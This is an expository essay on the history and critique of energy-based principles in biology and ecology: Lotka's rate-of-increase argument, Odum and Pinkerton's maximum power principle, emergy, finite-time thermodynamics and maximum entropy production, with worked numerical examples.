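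Economists later made the same objection to theories that derive value from entropy. *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* cites Lotka's dynamite passage as an early statement of the limits of such theories. Paul Samuelson, who drew on Lotka in his own work, called these theories "crackpot". Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen held that value comes from utility and pointed out that most people prefer a beaten egg to a raw one, even though the beaten egg has higher entropy.

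Lotka thought that energy has value for an organism because the organism can't live or reproduce without it. In his terms, food energy is one of the quantities u_j on which r depends. Its value is how much a little more of it would raise r, which depends on how much the organism already has.

### From rate of increase to energy capture

So far the argument concerns r, not energy flux. The swan that splits its energy 80/20 and the swan that splits it evenly both spend 100 units a day, so the energy flux through each bird is the same, but the first type grows faster.

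The condition for maximum r also implies that an animal should stop gathering food before reaching its highest possible intake. Suppose its food intake is proportional to √x, where x is the energy it spends on feeding. The food adds 2√x to r, and the fatigue of gathering it subtracts 0.1x. Then r is highest at x = 100, although intake would keep rising if the animal spent more energy.

| Energy spent on feeding | Food intake, relative | Net contribution to r |
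|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 144 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

An animal that spends 144 units on feeding takes in 20 percent more food than one that spends 100, but it grows more slowly. At the maximum of r, the fatigue from one more unit of feeding lowers r exactly as much as the extra food raises it. Bettencourt's reading of Lotka, in which fitness is the ability to obtain energy, fits the 1925 derivation poorly, because fitness there is r, and energy capture is one of several things that affect it.

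Lotka connects the two by claiming that the apparatus with which an animal senses its surroundings and responds to them is "primarily an energy capturing device", and that its other functions are secondary. As evidence, he points out that the eyes, ears, nose and taste buds sit near the mouth. Plants, which don't have to look for food, have no well-developed sense organs, except for the sensitive plants that eat flesh. He adds that people hardly notice oxygen, the one thing they consume that is available everywhere.

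The evidence is suggestive but weak. An animal that moves head first also meets predators, mates and obstacles head first, so sense organs near the mouth would be useful even if feeding were only one of their tasks. In Lotka's example of a person's daily budget, 500 kilocalories go to external work, of which only 180 go toward food and the rest toward housing, clothing, children and sundries. Counting part of that work as energy capture because housing and clothing save body heat would stretch the term to cover nearly everything a person does, and the claim would lose most of its content.

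Hall and McWhirter quote Hall's argument that an organism can divert energy to any need. This is a better link, but it holds only up to the point where, by Lotka's own condition, more energy is no longer worth what it takes to get it.

Lotka is also unclear about whose rate of increase, r, the animal's tastes should serve. He refers to the species' rate, but a taste for taking food from neighbors could spread among animals, as tall plants did in the invented wheat field, and slow the growth of the whole species. Lotka's condition holds for such a taste only if r is the rate of increase of the animal's own type relative to the other types present.

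### The maximal principle and the theory of games

Although Lotka was cautious about maximum laws, the mathematical biologist Rashevsky (1943), in *Outline of a new mathematical approach to general biology*, turned Lotka's idea into a formal postulate that the requirement of maximum total energy flow determines events in the living world. He gave it a form similar to Hamilton's principle in mechanics, which uses a condition on a single quantity to identify the path a body actually takes among all conceivable paths. Rashevsky applied the postulate to the fossil record, birth and death rates, and cell division.

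Physicists can justify Hamilton's principle by deriving it from Newton's laws of motion. Rashevsky's postulate has no comparable support, since Lotka had shown only that selection may raise the energy flux as long as some of the supply goes unused. The postulate also does not follow from the 1925 argument about preferences, in which r is the quantity maximized.

Lotka returned to the subject in 1945 with *The Law of Evolution as a Maximal Principle*. According to Information Philosopher's *Alfred Lotka*, an online profile, he still wanted a law of evolution to set beside the second law of thermodynamics, one that would describe evolution as a directed process in which some quantity reaches a maximum. He hesitated over what to call it.

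Lotka's 1948 paper, *Physical Aspects of Organic Evolution*, came from an address he gave in Chicago in December 1947. In it he stresses that structure and mechanism, which physical chemists can often ignore, matter most in evolution, because an organism's ability to capture energy depends on how it is built. That makes a general maximum law harder to find, for the same reason that physics alone can't determine the price of chocolate.

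The 1948 paper also cites *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analyzed choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They also gave conditions under which a numerical utility can describe an agent's preferences. Lotka had already compared the struggle for life to chess in 1925, with each animal as a piece surrounded by the zone in which it can sense others, and had recommended that biologists study military and naval tactics.

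Lotka's 1925 derivation takes the productivity of each activity as given, so it doesn't account for games, in which one organism's returns depend on what others do. In the formula for a predator's catch, c·v·s·N, the number of prey N depends on how hard other predators hunt. When they hunt more, an hour of hunting yields less, and the predator's best division of energy may change.

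## 1955: Odum and Pinkerton on the trade-off between speed and efficiency

Lotka had taken the yield of each activity as given, but in 1955 Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton studied how the yield of a single process depends on its speed. In their paper "Time's Speed Regulator" they argued that a process that converts energy wastes more the faster it runs, so its useful power peaks at an intermediate speed. They added that competition brings living systems to this peak.

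According to Hall and McWhirter, Odum had wondered why photosynthesis is so inefficient. Pianka, in *Laws of Thermodynamics*, estimates that plants store only about 1 percent of incoming sunlight as chemical energy. If storing more energy helps a plant reproduce, more than two billion years of selection should have made photosynthesis more efficient. Odum and Pinkerton answered that a plant could waste less energy only by working more slowly.

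### The linear case

Call the force that drives a process X1 and the load it works against X2. When a large battery charges a small one, X1 is the voltage of the large battery and X2 that of the small one. In the simplest case, the flow is proportional to the difference between them:

J = L·(X1 − X2)

Here L is the conductance, which measures how easily the process runs. The power going in is X1·J, the useful power coming out is X2·J, and the efficiency is X2/X1. Useful power is therefore

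L·X2·(X1 − X2) = L·[X1²/4 − (X2 − X1/2)²]

A square can't be negative, so useful power is highest when the squared term is zero, at X2 = X1/2. The efficiency is then 50 percent. With X1 = 10 and L = 1, the figures are:

| Load | Flow | Power in | Useful power | Heat | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
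| 8 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

At a load of 10, the two forces balance and nothing flows. Loads of 2 and 8 give the same useful power, but the lighter load uses four times as much energy.

By Lotka's principle that selection raises the energy flux, a different row would be best. Both the power going in and the heat are greatest with no load, when the process does no useful work. Odum and Pinkerton changed which machine counts as best by replacing flux with useful power.

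The peak was known before Odum and Pinkerton. *The underdamped Brownian duet and stochastic linear irreversible thermodynamics* (2017) traces the idea of choosing a load to maximize power to the nineteenth-century engineer Moritz von Jacobi. Odum and Pinkerton derived their version from the work of Lars Onsager, Ilya Prigogine and other founders of non-equilibrium thermodynamics. Hall and McWhirter summarize the conclusion as maximum power at about 50 percent of the ideal "reversible" efficiency, which a process reaches only by running infinitely slowly.

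The derivation assumes that the load can change but the conductance can't. A second machine with L = 2 produces 32 units of useful power at a load of 8, more than the first machine's best output of 25. Its efficiency is 80 percent. Evolution can improve an organism's machinery as well as its load, so a more efficient organism may also be more powerful. An observer can't tell from an efficiency of 80 percent whether it results from better machinery or a heavier load.

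### Atwood's machine

Odum and Pinkerton began with Atwood's machine, a rope over a pulley with a weight on each end. Hall, quoted in Hall and McWhirter, describes it as a mine hoist in which a descending basket of rocks pulls up a basket of coal. If the rocks are much heavier than the coal, a little coal shoots up and most of the energy becomes heat when the rocks hit the ground. If the baskets nearly balance, a lot of coal rises very slowly. Hall says useful power is greatest when the rocks weigh about twice as much as the coal.

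That is the answer for the linear case, which would apply if the baskets moved through thick oil and quickly settled at a speed proportional to the difference in their weights. With negligible friction, the baskets accelerate all the way. Let x be the load divided by the driving weight. The difference between the weights pulls on both masses, so the acceleration is

a = g·(1 − x)/(1 + x)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Starting from rest, the baskets take √(2h/a) to travel a height h. The work done on the load is proportional to x, so the average useful power is proportional to

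x·√((1 − x)/(1 + x))

This is highest when x² + x = 1, which gives x = 0.618. The rocks should weigh about 1.6 times as much as the coal, and the efficiency is 62 percent. For a driving weight of 10 kilograms that falls 2 meters, the results are:

| Load | Time | Work done on the load | Average useful power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.8 s | 39 J | 50 W | 20% |
| 5 kg | 1.1 s | 98 J | 89 W | 50% |
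| 6.2 kg | 1.3 s | 122 J | 92 W | 62% |
| 9 kg | 2.8 s | 176 J | 63 W | 90% |

Hall's ratio gives only 4 percent less than the maximum, so it is a good rule for a miner. But the best efficiency also depends on the time between runs. If the miners need 10 seconds to empty and refill the baskets, the best load is about 9 kilograms, because the travel time is now a small part of the cycle. With the same pulley and driving weight, the efficiency at maximum power rises from 62 to 90 percent.

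### The engine of Curzon and Ahlborn

A heat engine reaches the limit of 1 − Tc/Th only if it runs infinitely slowly, because heat flows into the engine only when the engine is cooler than its source. Andresen, Salamon and Berry (1984), in *Thermodynamics in finite time*, ask whether anyone is interested in a factory that makes cars infinitely slowly. In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn found that an engine limited by the rate of heat flow has an efficiency at maximum power of

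1 − √(Tc/Th)

Salamon, Hoffmann and colleagues (2001), in *What Conditions Make Minimum Entropy Production Equivalent to Maximum Power Production?*, derive the formula for a model power plant in which heat meets resistance only on its way in. Let T be the temperature on the hot side of the engine. Heat enters at the rate K·(Th − T), where K is the heat conductance, and the engine converts the fraction 1 − Tc/T into work. Lowering T brings in more heat but converts less of it, and the product is highest at T = √(Th·Tc). If Th is 600 kelvins, Tc is 300 kelvins and K is one kilowatt per kelvin, the engine performs as follows:

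| Temperature on the engine's hot side | Heat in | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 K | 0 kW | 50% | 0 kW |
| 500 K | 100 kW | 40% | 40 kW |
| 424 K | 176 kW | 29% | 51 kW |
| 350 K | 250 kW | 14% | 36 kW |

An efficiency of 29 percent is 59 percent of the 50 percent limit, somewhat more than Odum and Pinkerton's figure of one half. In general, the ratio of the efficiency to its limit is 1/(1 + √(Tc/Th)). It approaches one half as the two temperatures approach each other, so their figure is the special case of a small temperature difference.

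In *Maximum Power Efficiency* (2025), the two physicists recall that two journals rejected their note. The referee for the journal that accepted it found no error but doubted the result's relevance. According to *The maximum power efficiency 1-√τ* (2015), the result has since become a landmark in the study of many kinds of energy converter.

An engine's operator may have goals other than maximum power. Salamon and colleagues compare a driver who is late for an appointment five miles away, and should maximize power, with one who is low on fuel five miles from a gas station, and should not. If a plant's operator can also choose how fast to burn fuel, maximizing power means burning it without limit. For a plant that buys fuel and sells power, the most profitable setting lies between maximum power and minimum waste, depending on the prices of fuel and power.

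### Photosynthesis, respiration and feeding

Odum and Pinkerton's biological examples included photosynthesis, metabolism and the capture of food. Photosynthesis faces a trade-off between speed and efficiency because the energy a leaf stores in its chemical products also pushes the reactions backward. If the leaf stored nearly all the available energy it absorbed, the reactions would run almost as fast in reverse as forward, and the leaf would make almost no sugar.

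But this can't explain a figure as low as 1 percent. A mole of red photons carries about 176 kilojoules. Fixing a mole of carbon dioxide takes at least eight moles of photons and stores about 480 kilojoules, so the chemistry can store at most about a third of the energy in absorbed red light. Most of the remaining loss occurs because some light misses the leaves, some has wavelengths that chlorophyll can't use, and in bright sun the leaf absorbs light faster than it can process it.

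Odum (1977) wrote in *The Ecosystem, Energy, and Human Values* that maximum power requires each step to disperse half the energy and store the other half. Seven such steps in a row would leave less than 1 percent of the energy, but this doesn't explain the low figure, because running every step at 50 percent doesn't maximize the chain's output. Suppose the same flow passes through two steps with conductances of 1 and 2, and the driving force is again 10.

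| Setting | Efficiency of first step | Efficiency of second step | Useful power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step at 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Best for the whole chain | 67% | 75% | 16.7 |

Power is greatest at an overall efficiency of 50 percent, however many steps the chain has, as long as the flow stays linear and nothing leaks away. Hall and McWhirter report a similar point from Odum, that parts of a system that specialize in storage can work at more than 50 percent efficiency to maximize the power of the whole.

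Respiration seems at first to fit the 50 percent result better. A cell that burns a mole of glucose releases about 2,870 kilojoules of available energy and makes about 30 moles of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. In a cell, a mole of ATP holds about 50 kilojoules, so the efficiency is about 52 percent. In the linear model, power would be greatest at 28.7 ATP molecules per glucose.

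The agreement is weak evidence, because chemical reactions follow the linear law only near equilibrium. Thermodynamics fixes the ratio of a reaction's forward rate to its reverse rate at exp(X1 − X2), where the forces are in units of thermal energy, about 2.6 kilojoules per mole at body temperature. It does not determine the two rates separately. A heavier load may speed up the reverse reaction or slow down the forward one, and the best efficiency depends on which happens. With X1 = 10, the three cases compare as follows:

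| How the load acts | Flow | Best load | Efficiency at maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law | 10 − X2 | 5 | 50% |
| It speeds up the reverse reaction | 1 − exp(X2 − 10) | 7.8 | 78% |
| It slows down the forward reaction | exp(10 − X2) − 1 | 1.0 | 10% |

Efficiency at maximum power also varies among tiny machines such as the protein motors in cells. *Efficiency of isothermal molecular machines at maximum power* (2012) derives 50 percent for machines near equilibrium and other values for machines far from it. *Efficiency of autonomous soft nano-machines at maximum power* (2010) identifies some that approach zero efficiency at maximum power, although they could be reasonably efficient at slightly lower power. All of these machines face a trade-off between power and efficiency under heavy loads. In the motors modeled in *Maximum power operation of interacting molecular motors* (2013),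 efficiency reaches 100 percent only at the load that stalls the motor, where its power is zero.

Feeding raises a different problem, because an animal has to work for its input. Suppose that each unit of energy that enters the process has already used up 0.4 units in searching, carrying and digesting. In the linear example with X1 = 10, the net gain is

(X2 − 4)·(10 − X2)

which is highest at a load of 7. There the net gain is 9 units, compared with 5 units at a load of 5. If c is what the animal pays per unit of input, the best efficiency is (1 + c)/2, which rises from 50 percent for free food toward 100 percent as food becomes more expensive to get. A defender of the maximum power principle could say that only the net gain is useful power, and that the animal maximizes it. That is reasonable, but then the principle no longer predicts an efficiency of 50 percent.

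Odum and Pinkerton also made an exception for scarcity. Hall and McWhirter quote them as saying that where raw materials are limited, "a higher efficiency is the best arrangement". The linear example shows why, at least for an organism with sole use of a fixed store of energy. From 100 units, a load of 5 produces 50 units of useful work in 2 units of time, while a load of 8 produces 80 in 5. If the organism has to share the store, a faster rival may use it up first.

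### From the existence of a peak to selection for it

Useful power is zero both with no load and with a load that stops the process, so it has to peak somewhere in between. This physical constraint applies to a pulley as well as to a plant, but it doesn't establish that living systems work at the peak. Odum later wrote, in a passage that Hall and McWhirter quote, that "systems that prevail are those with loading adjusted to operate at the peak" of the curve that relates power to efficiency.

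Selection can have this effect only if organisms vary in their load and pass the differences on to their offspring. The rate of increase, r, must also rise with useful power and must not depend on anything else that changes with the load. This last condition often fails, because a lighter load requires more food, and getting it can mean more time exposed to predators.

Near the peak, such side effects matter more than power does. In the linear example, raising the load from 5 to 6 reduces useful power by 4 percent, from 25 to 24, but reduces energy intake by 20 percent, from 50 to 40. Even a small benefit from eating less would favor the heavier load. Selection on useful power alone would be weak near the peak, as with Lotka's small errors of valuation, because any efficiency between 40 and 60 percent gives at least 96 percent of the maximum power.

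In Boyle's computer models, selection finds the peak in power under conditions that Boyle chose. *02 OamLab V1.10* (2017) simulates chains of Atwood's machines that compete for a scarce resource, reproduce by splitting and mutate. When fitness depended on both the time needed to reproduce and the efficiency of energy use, power peaked at an efficiency of about 62 percent, and the machines converged on that efficiency. This matches the value calculated for weights that start from rest. In a related model, *03 MppLab V1.09*, where the machines form webs and compete for energy, the corresponding efficiency was about 50 percent.

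Boyle presents both models as examples of the maximum power principle. The first supports it only weakly, because Boyle built a reward for speed and thrift into the definition of fitness. It still has to be shown that an organism's r rewards them in the same way. The models' different results do support the view that each system has its own best efficiency. According to *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production*, the best combination of load and speed has to be found empirically for each system.

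*Thermodynamics of metabolic energy conversion under muscle load* models a muscle as a converter between a supply of food energy and a sink for waste, with resistance at both connections. In a simplified version, power peaks when the converter's resistance equals the combined resistance of the connections. Raising it further increases efficiency but lowers power. The paper rejects maximum power as a fundamental principle and treats it as one possible operating condition, which the ordinary laws of thermodynamics and the conditions at the muscle's boundaries are enough to describe.

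In the linear example, efficiency keeps rising until the process stalls, but a living muscle uses energy even when it does no work. If the linear machine uses 25 extra units of energy at every load, its useful power still peaks at a load of 5, where the efficiency is 33 percent. Its highest efficiency, 38 percent, occurs at a load of about 7, where the useful power is 21 instead of 25. A muscle at its most efficient point therefore gives up some power, but not all of it, as the original linear machine does when it nears a stall. *Thermodynamic bounds and general properties of optimal efficiency and power* (2014) finds that for linear machines in general, efficiency at maximum power is at most 50 percent of the ideal.

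In mice, a fast muscle that extends the toes contracts about three times as fast as the soleus, a slow muscle in the calf, and uses about three times as much energy at rest. Fast fibers produce more power, but because they use more energy at rest, an animal does better with slow fibers wherever these are strong enough for the job. If selection always favored the more powerful muscle, it would be hard to explain why mice have a soleus. Odum could have replied that the slow muscle saves energy that the mouse uses elsewhere, so the whole animal gains power. To test this, a physiologist would have to define useful power for a whole mouse and measure it with different mixtures of fibers.

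The muscle study's objection is decisive against treating maximum power as a new law of thermodynamics, as Odum later did. It is less decisive against the claim about selection, because the laws of thermodynamics do not determine which operating condition an organism will evolve. To predict that, biologists need to know how r changes with the load. A single efficiency figure is poor evidence, because 50 percent may be far from the power peak in one organism and 10 percent may be at the peak in another. A more informative experiment is to vary the load on the same organism, find where its useful power peaks, and measure how close to that point it normally works.

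## 1960 to 2002: Odum's principle for ecosystems and economies, and its critics

The 1955 result concerned a single process with an adjustable load. Over the next four decades Odum extended it to forests, cities and nations, which have no single load to adjust. To explain why such systems should also run near maximum power, he relied on feedback, arguing that a system that uses captured energy to capture more will displace systems that don't.

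### Feedback from stored energy

In his 1977 paper on human values, Odum drew the basic unit of ecosystems and economies as an energy source, a store and a loop. Energy flows from the source into the store, where some of it is used to help pump in more and some is lost to decay. A plant does this when it builds leaves out of sugar and the leaves catch more light. In *Emergy Evaluation*, Odum (1998) calls the loop autocatalytic, a term from chemistry for a reaction whose product speeds it up, and counts it among the designs that prevail.

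Here is an invented example of how effective such a loop can be. One patch of ground gains 10 units of stored energy a year from plant litter that blows in, regardless of how much it already holds. On a second patch, living plants capture enough light to add 0.3 units a year for every unit already stored. Both patches lose stored energy at a rate of 10 percent a year. The litter patch starts empty, and the living patch starts with one unit.

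| Year | Litter patch | Living patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 7 |
| 20 | 86 | 55 |
| 23 | 90 | 99 |
| 30 | 95 | 403 |

The litter patch can never hold more than 100 units, while the living patch keeps growing until its plants run short of light, water or nutrients.

This is a good argument for feedback but a weaker one for maximum power. Every organism has such a loop, so real competition is between loops, and the outcome depends on gain minus loss. Suppose a third patch gains 0.5 units a year per unit of plants but loses 0.35. For its size, it takes in two thirds more energy than the living patch in the table, yet it grows at 15 percent a year, while the living patch grows at 20 percent.

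Odum (1996) also lists features that self-organized systems share, including an advantage for the units that establish themselves first. If early arrivals can keep that advantage, the design with the most power need not win.

### From a design rule to a fourth law

In 1970 Odum wrote that under competition, selection favors systems that invest energy in their own structure in ways that maximize their use of available energy. He had to reconcile this with work by the geologists Luna Leopold and Walter Langbein, who had found that streams meander and so lose their potential energy more slowly than they would in straight channels. Odum answered that energy that turns into heat too quickly never passes through a store and so can't feed back.

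Hall and McWhirter cite the same work as evidence that meandering streams collect and dissipate more energy. But a metric ton of water that descends 100 meters loses 981 kilojoules of potential energy whatever route it takes. A finding is poor support for the principle if it fits both when streams dissipate energy slowly and when they dissipate a lot.

By 1995 Odum had changed his wording to say that the designs that prevail maximize energy intake, energy transformation, and the uses of energy that reinforce production and efficiency. In general no design can maximize all of these at once, since intake, useful power and efficiency are highest at different loads in the linear example from 1955. The 1998 paper ranks intake first and efficient use second. Taken literally, that ranking would select the machine with no load, which does no useful work.

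In 1963 Odum proposed natural selection as the fourth law of thermodynamics, and in 1994 he suggested the maximum power principle instead. According to *Thermoeconomics*, Georgescu-Roegen used the term "fourth law" for a claim that matter in a closed system such as a human society must become ever more disordered, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman used it for a suspected tendency of the biosphere to become more diverse and complex.

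Odum's principle is a hypothesis about selection, because it holds, if at all, only where alternative designs compete. The established laws of thermodynamics apply without rivals or inheritance, to a gas in a flask as well as to a forest. Calling Odum's principle a law of thermodynamics adds nothing to the evidence for it.

### Growth and thrift in societies

In a paper written for a press conference in January 1974, during the oil crisis, Odum applied the principle to nations. Societies win, he wrote, if they maximize their useful power from all sources and direct it flexibly toward whatever affects their survival. While untapped energy remains, the principle favors fast growth even if it is wasteful, just as weeds win on bare ground by covering it quickly. Once all the sources are in use, it favors durable, diverse systems that don't try to grow, like an old forest.

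The same policy can therefore help a society in one period and harm it in another. Odum thought that subsidies for growth, dense cities and heavy use of cars had returned more than they used while they sped up the flow of new energy. Once no new energy was left to tap, maintaining them would only use up resources.

Odum also insisted on counting net energy, which is the energy left after subtracting what was used to obtain it. If oil shale contains ten units of energy and mining and processing it takes nine, the net energy is one unit.

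Hall, quoted in Hall and McWhirter, recalls that in the 1960s Odum wanted the United States to stay in the race for fossil fuels, although many of his students wanted less industry and less pollution. Odum believed that more restrained societies might be more efficient, but that others would overtake them while fuel was abundant. Near the end of his life, in *A Prosperous Way Down*, he argued that declining fuel supplies would favor societies that learned to economize.

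The argument is plausible for rivals who draw on the same oil field, since one can burn whatever the other leaves in the ground. The historical evidence is weaker. Hall and McWhirter reproduce a list of machines that runs from a man pushing a lever (0.05 horsepower) through a steam engine of 1800 (40 horsepower) to a nuclear power plant of 1970 (1.5 million horsepower). The list shows that people built ever more powerful machines, but not that societies disappeared because their machines were weaker. People who simply liked warmth, light and travel would have produced the same trend.

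Odum's advice also depends on knowing whether new energy sources remain. In 1974 he argued that solar technology would never be a major substitute for fossil fuels, because it could not compete without a subsidy from them. Solar panels have since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity. His mistake about panels does not refute his claim about selection, but a society that wants to follow the principle has to make this kind of estimate.

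### Emergy and maximum empower

A joule of sunlight and a joule of electricity are equal amounts of energy, but people can do far more with the electricity. Odum therefore looked for a common measure and called it emergy, with an "m". Emergy, measured in emjoules, is the available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, used up directly and indirectly to make something. Transformity is the emergy needed per joule of the product, and empower is the flow of emergy per unit of time.

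A simple food chain shows how these quantities relate. Suppose that plants store a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches them, matching Odum's 1977 figure of 1,000 solar calories per calorie for plants, and that each later step keeps a tenth of the energy it receives.

| Flow | Energy, joules a day | Transformity, solar emjoules per joule | Empower, solar emjoules a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
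| Plants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Grazers | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Predators | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Predators hardly count when measured in joules, although they may control how many grazers there are and so how much the plants grow. Odum restated his principle as maximum empower so that it would apply to all levels at once and not favor those with the most joules, since every level counts equally when measured in emergy. In 1977 he put electricity at 7,200 solar calories per calorie and the work of an educated person at 2 million.

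Emergy measures what went into a product, however wastefully it was used. If the predators in the table got only 5 joules a day from the same grazers, their transformity would double to 200,000 and their empower would stay the same. Odum replies that every product has a lowest possible transformity, and that a higher one may indicate inefficiency. He had also written in 1977 that energy used measures value only in systems that have been through selection for maximum power. Anyone who reads emergy as value therefore already assumes that the principle is true, so emergy values can't be evidence for it.

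Emergy accounting has its own difficulties. Wool and meat from one flock are each assigned all the emergy of the sheep's feed, so adding them together counts the feed twice. *Self-organization and the Maximum Empower Principle in the Framework of max-plus Algebra* (2017) criticizes the principle for lacking a mathematical formulation and uses an algebra in which taking the larger of two numbers replaces adding them. Hall and McWhirter say that nobody has settled how far back in time to trace the energy that went into a product, but that analysts use emergy routinely and effectively.

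One such use was in a lawsuit over 84 hectares of mangroves that a landowner had destroyed in Florida. Odum multiplied the energy that the site received from tides, fresh water and rain by their transformities. He converted the result into money using the ratio of emergy use to economic output in the United States, which gave $320,000 a year. He then assumed that each unit of natural emergy attracts seven units of purchased emergy. This raised the figure to about $2.6 million, seven eighths of which depends on the assumed ratio. The fish and wood had a market value in the thousands of dollars. The landowner settled out of court.

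### Objections to the thermodynamics

Silvert (1982), in *The theory of power and efficiency in ecology*, rejected the standard analysis based on Atwood's machine and argued that the best efficiency depends on the system. For animals that forage in water, Silvert calculated an efficiency below 50 percent in smooth flow and up to 67 percent in turbulent flow.

A simple model gives the same limits. An animal that swims at speed v meets food at a rate proportional to v. The power it needs for swimming is proportional to v² in smooth flow and v³ in turbulent flow, so its net gain is

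a·v − b·v²  or  a·v − b·v³

where a and b are constants. The gain is highest when swimming uses half of the food energy in smooth flow, or a third of it in turbulent flow. The animal keeps the other half or two thirds, minus whatever its body uses at rest.

This refutes Odum's 1977 statement that maximum power requires 50 percent efficiency at every step. It does not refute the weaker claim that each system has some best load. Odum's later writing fits that claim better, since the 1998 paper refers to "the optimal loading for maximum empower" without giving a percentage. Silvert still found it plausible that broad classes of organisms share one efficiency.

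Månsson and McGlade criticized the maximum power principle more broadly in *Oecologia* in 1993. They argued that data and models contradict it on many scales, and that it therefore can't be a general principle of evolution in ecosystems. They also saw no workable way to add up the many forms of energy in an ecosystem into one quantity of available work. Wood and corn hold similar amounts of energy per kilogram, for example, but a swan can digest only the corn. Odum used emergy to account for such differences, but it still assigns each thing a single number, while the value of more food or light to an organism depends on what else it lacks.

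The ecologist Bernard Patten replied in the same journal with *Toward a more holistic ecology, and science* (1993), where he denied that the critics had "wholly discredited" Odum's use of energy concepts. He conceded that Odum had not provided a definitive theory and may have neglected refinements from microscopic thermodynamics, but he doubted that ecology needs those refinements. He credited Odum with "some of the first shaky stepping stones" across the complexity of ecosystems. This is a fair defense of Odum's importance, but it doesn't answer the charge that the data contradict the principle.

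Odum replied two years later in *Energy-Systems Concepts and Self-Organization* (1995). He complained of "straw dummies" and accused his critics, among whom he listed Patten, of trying to explain one scale by examining separate parts on a smaller one. The point about scale is legitimate, since a forest can have regularities that no one would guess from a single leaf. But to defend maximum power this way, Odum needed evidence that whole forests reach the maximum, and a reason why they would.

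### Selection without reproducing ecosystems

A forest doesn't inherit its traits from parent forests the way a swan inherits its traits from parent swans. Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, point out that Lotka worked mainly at the level of organisms and Odum at the level of ecosystems. They suspect that confusion between the levels has slowed the use of both men's ideas, and they find no widely accepted derivation of the maximum power principle.

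Odum thought that a larger system could lead its members to behave in ways that maximize the system's power, through "competition of variant patterns for survival". In his 1977 paper, he described individual human choices as a way of trying out alternatives until humanity finds the patterns with the greatest energy flow. He also held that a system under competition will not develop high-quality energy, such as that in a top predator, unless that energy returns as much benefit to its source as it drained.

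Parasites are a problem for that claim. A fungus that lives on wheat takes energy from the plant and gives nothing back. It persists because its spores reach other wheat plants, whether or not it benefits the field.

The claim holds better where the benefit comes back to the organism that provides it. Clover feeds sugar to bacteria in its roots, and the bacteria supply it with nitrogen. A clover plant with better bacteria grows faster than its neighbors, so ordinary selection among plants can strengthen this exchange. This works only if the clover keeps most of the nitrogen. Lotka's argument about circulating matter depends on the same condition.

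Hall and McWhirter say that modern science usually explains the behavior of whole systems as the collective effect of selection among individuals. This mechanism doesn't guarantee Odum's result. Selection among individual plants cut the seed output of the invented wheat field. The Estonian researchers selected among whole plots instead, but nobody does that for forests.

Even without reproducing, ecosystems might also differ in how long they last. Selection would then favor durability, which doesn't necessarily go with high power. A crust of lichens on desert soil takes in little energy but may outlast a productive marsh.

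### What counts as useful

Odum's 1998 paper defines useful energy as available energy that increases the system's production and efficiency. Hall and McWhirter define it as the energy that an organism absorbs and uses for survival and reproduction. The second definition risks making the principle circular, because if "useful" means whatever helps a system survive, survivors will always have had a lot of useful power.

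In the invented wheat field, the principle's prediction depends on whether the energy in the stems counts as useful. If only seed counts, useful power fell by a quarter as the tall plants took over, contrary to the principle. If stems also count, because they win light, the short and tall fields have equal useful power, and the principle does not predict which will prevail.

A defender can avoid circular reasoning by choosing a measure before seeing which competitors win. Odum's definition allows this, since an ecologist can measure a forest's production without knowing its future. The principle can then be tested, and may turn out to be false.

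Hall, again quoted by Hall and McWhirter, writes of the principle that Odum "never really tested it" and sometimes said that, like natural selection, it was extremely difficult if not impossible to test directly. But natural selection is easier to test than this comparison implies. Biologists can measure inherited differences and rates of increase, and they have watched one type replace another in many experiments. An equivalent test of Odum's principle would be to measure the useful power of competing types and see whether the more powerful one wins. Later researchers have tried this in the laboratory and the field. But among the studies that cite Odum and Pinkerton, Chapman and colleagues found none that measured power output as a function of efficiency, which was the core of the 1955 argument.

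### Maximum entropy production

The related maximum entropy production principle drops the requirement that power be useful. According to this principle, a system kept away from equilibrium settles into the state that produces entropy as fast as the constraints allow. At a fixed temperature, entropy production is the rate at which available energy turns into heat, divided by the temperature. In the best-known application, Garth Paltridge calculated in 1975 how heat would move between the equator and the poles if the atmosphere maximized entropy production, and got roughly the observed temperatures.

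The linear example from 1955 shows how the two principles differ. Loads of 2 and 8 give the same useful power, but the load of 2 produces 16 times as much heat. Maximum entropy production therefore favors the load of 2. Maximum useful power favors neither load when fuel is plentiful, and favors the load of 8 when fuel is scarce.

Hall and McWhirter reject dissipation as the target of selection. They argue that an organism survives and reproduces by means of the energy it puts to use, and that selection favors high entropy production "only incidentally". The linear machine shows how this can happen. With no load, it uses 100 units of energy per unit of time and builds nothing. At a load of 5, it uses 50 and does 25 units of useful work. If 25 units are enough to build another machine, and fuel is plentiful, there will be four machines after two units of time, together using 200 units of energy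 per unit of time. Dissipation ends up higher because the machines used some of their energy to build more machines instead of maximizing dissipation at the start.

Odum considered maximum entropy production another name for maximum power, provided that the products of using power help generate more of it. Chapman and colleagues assign the two principles to different phases of an ecosystem's development. A young ecosystem puts its energy intake into growth and maximizes power, while in a mature one decay balances growth, so all the energy it takes in ends up as heat. The two principles then nearly agree, but only about the total intake of a mature ecosystem. They still disagree about which of two organisms with equal useful power should win. Hall and McWhirter have the better argument on that question, because wasting energy doesn't help an organism.

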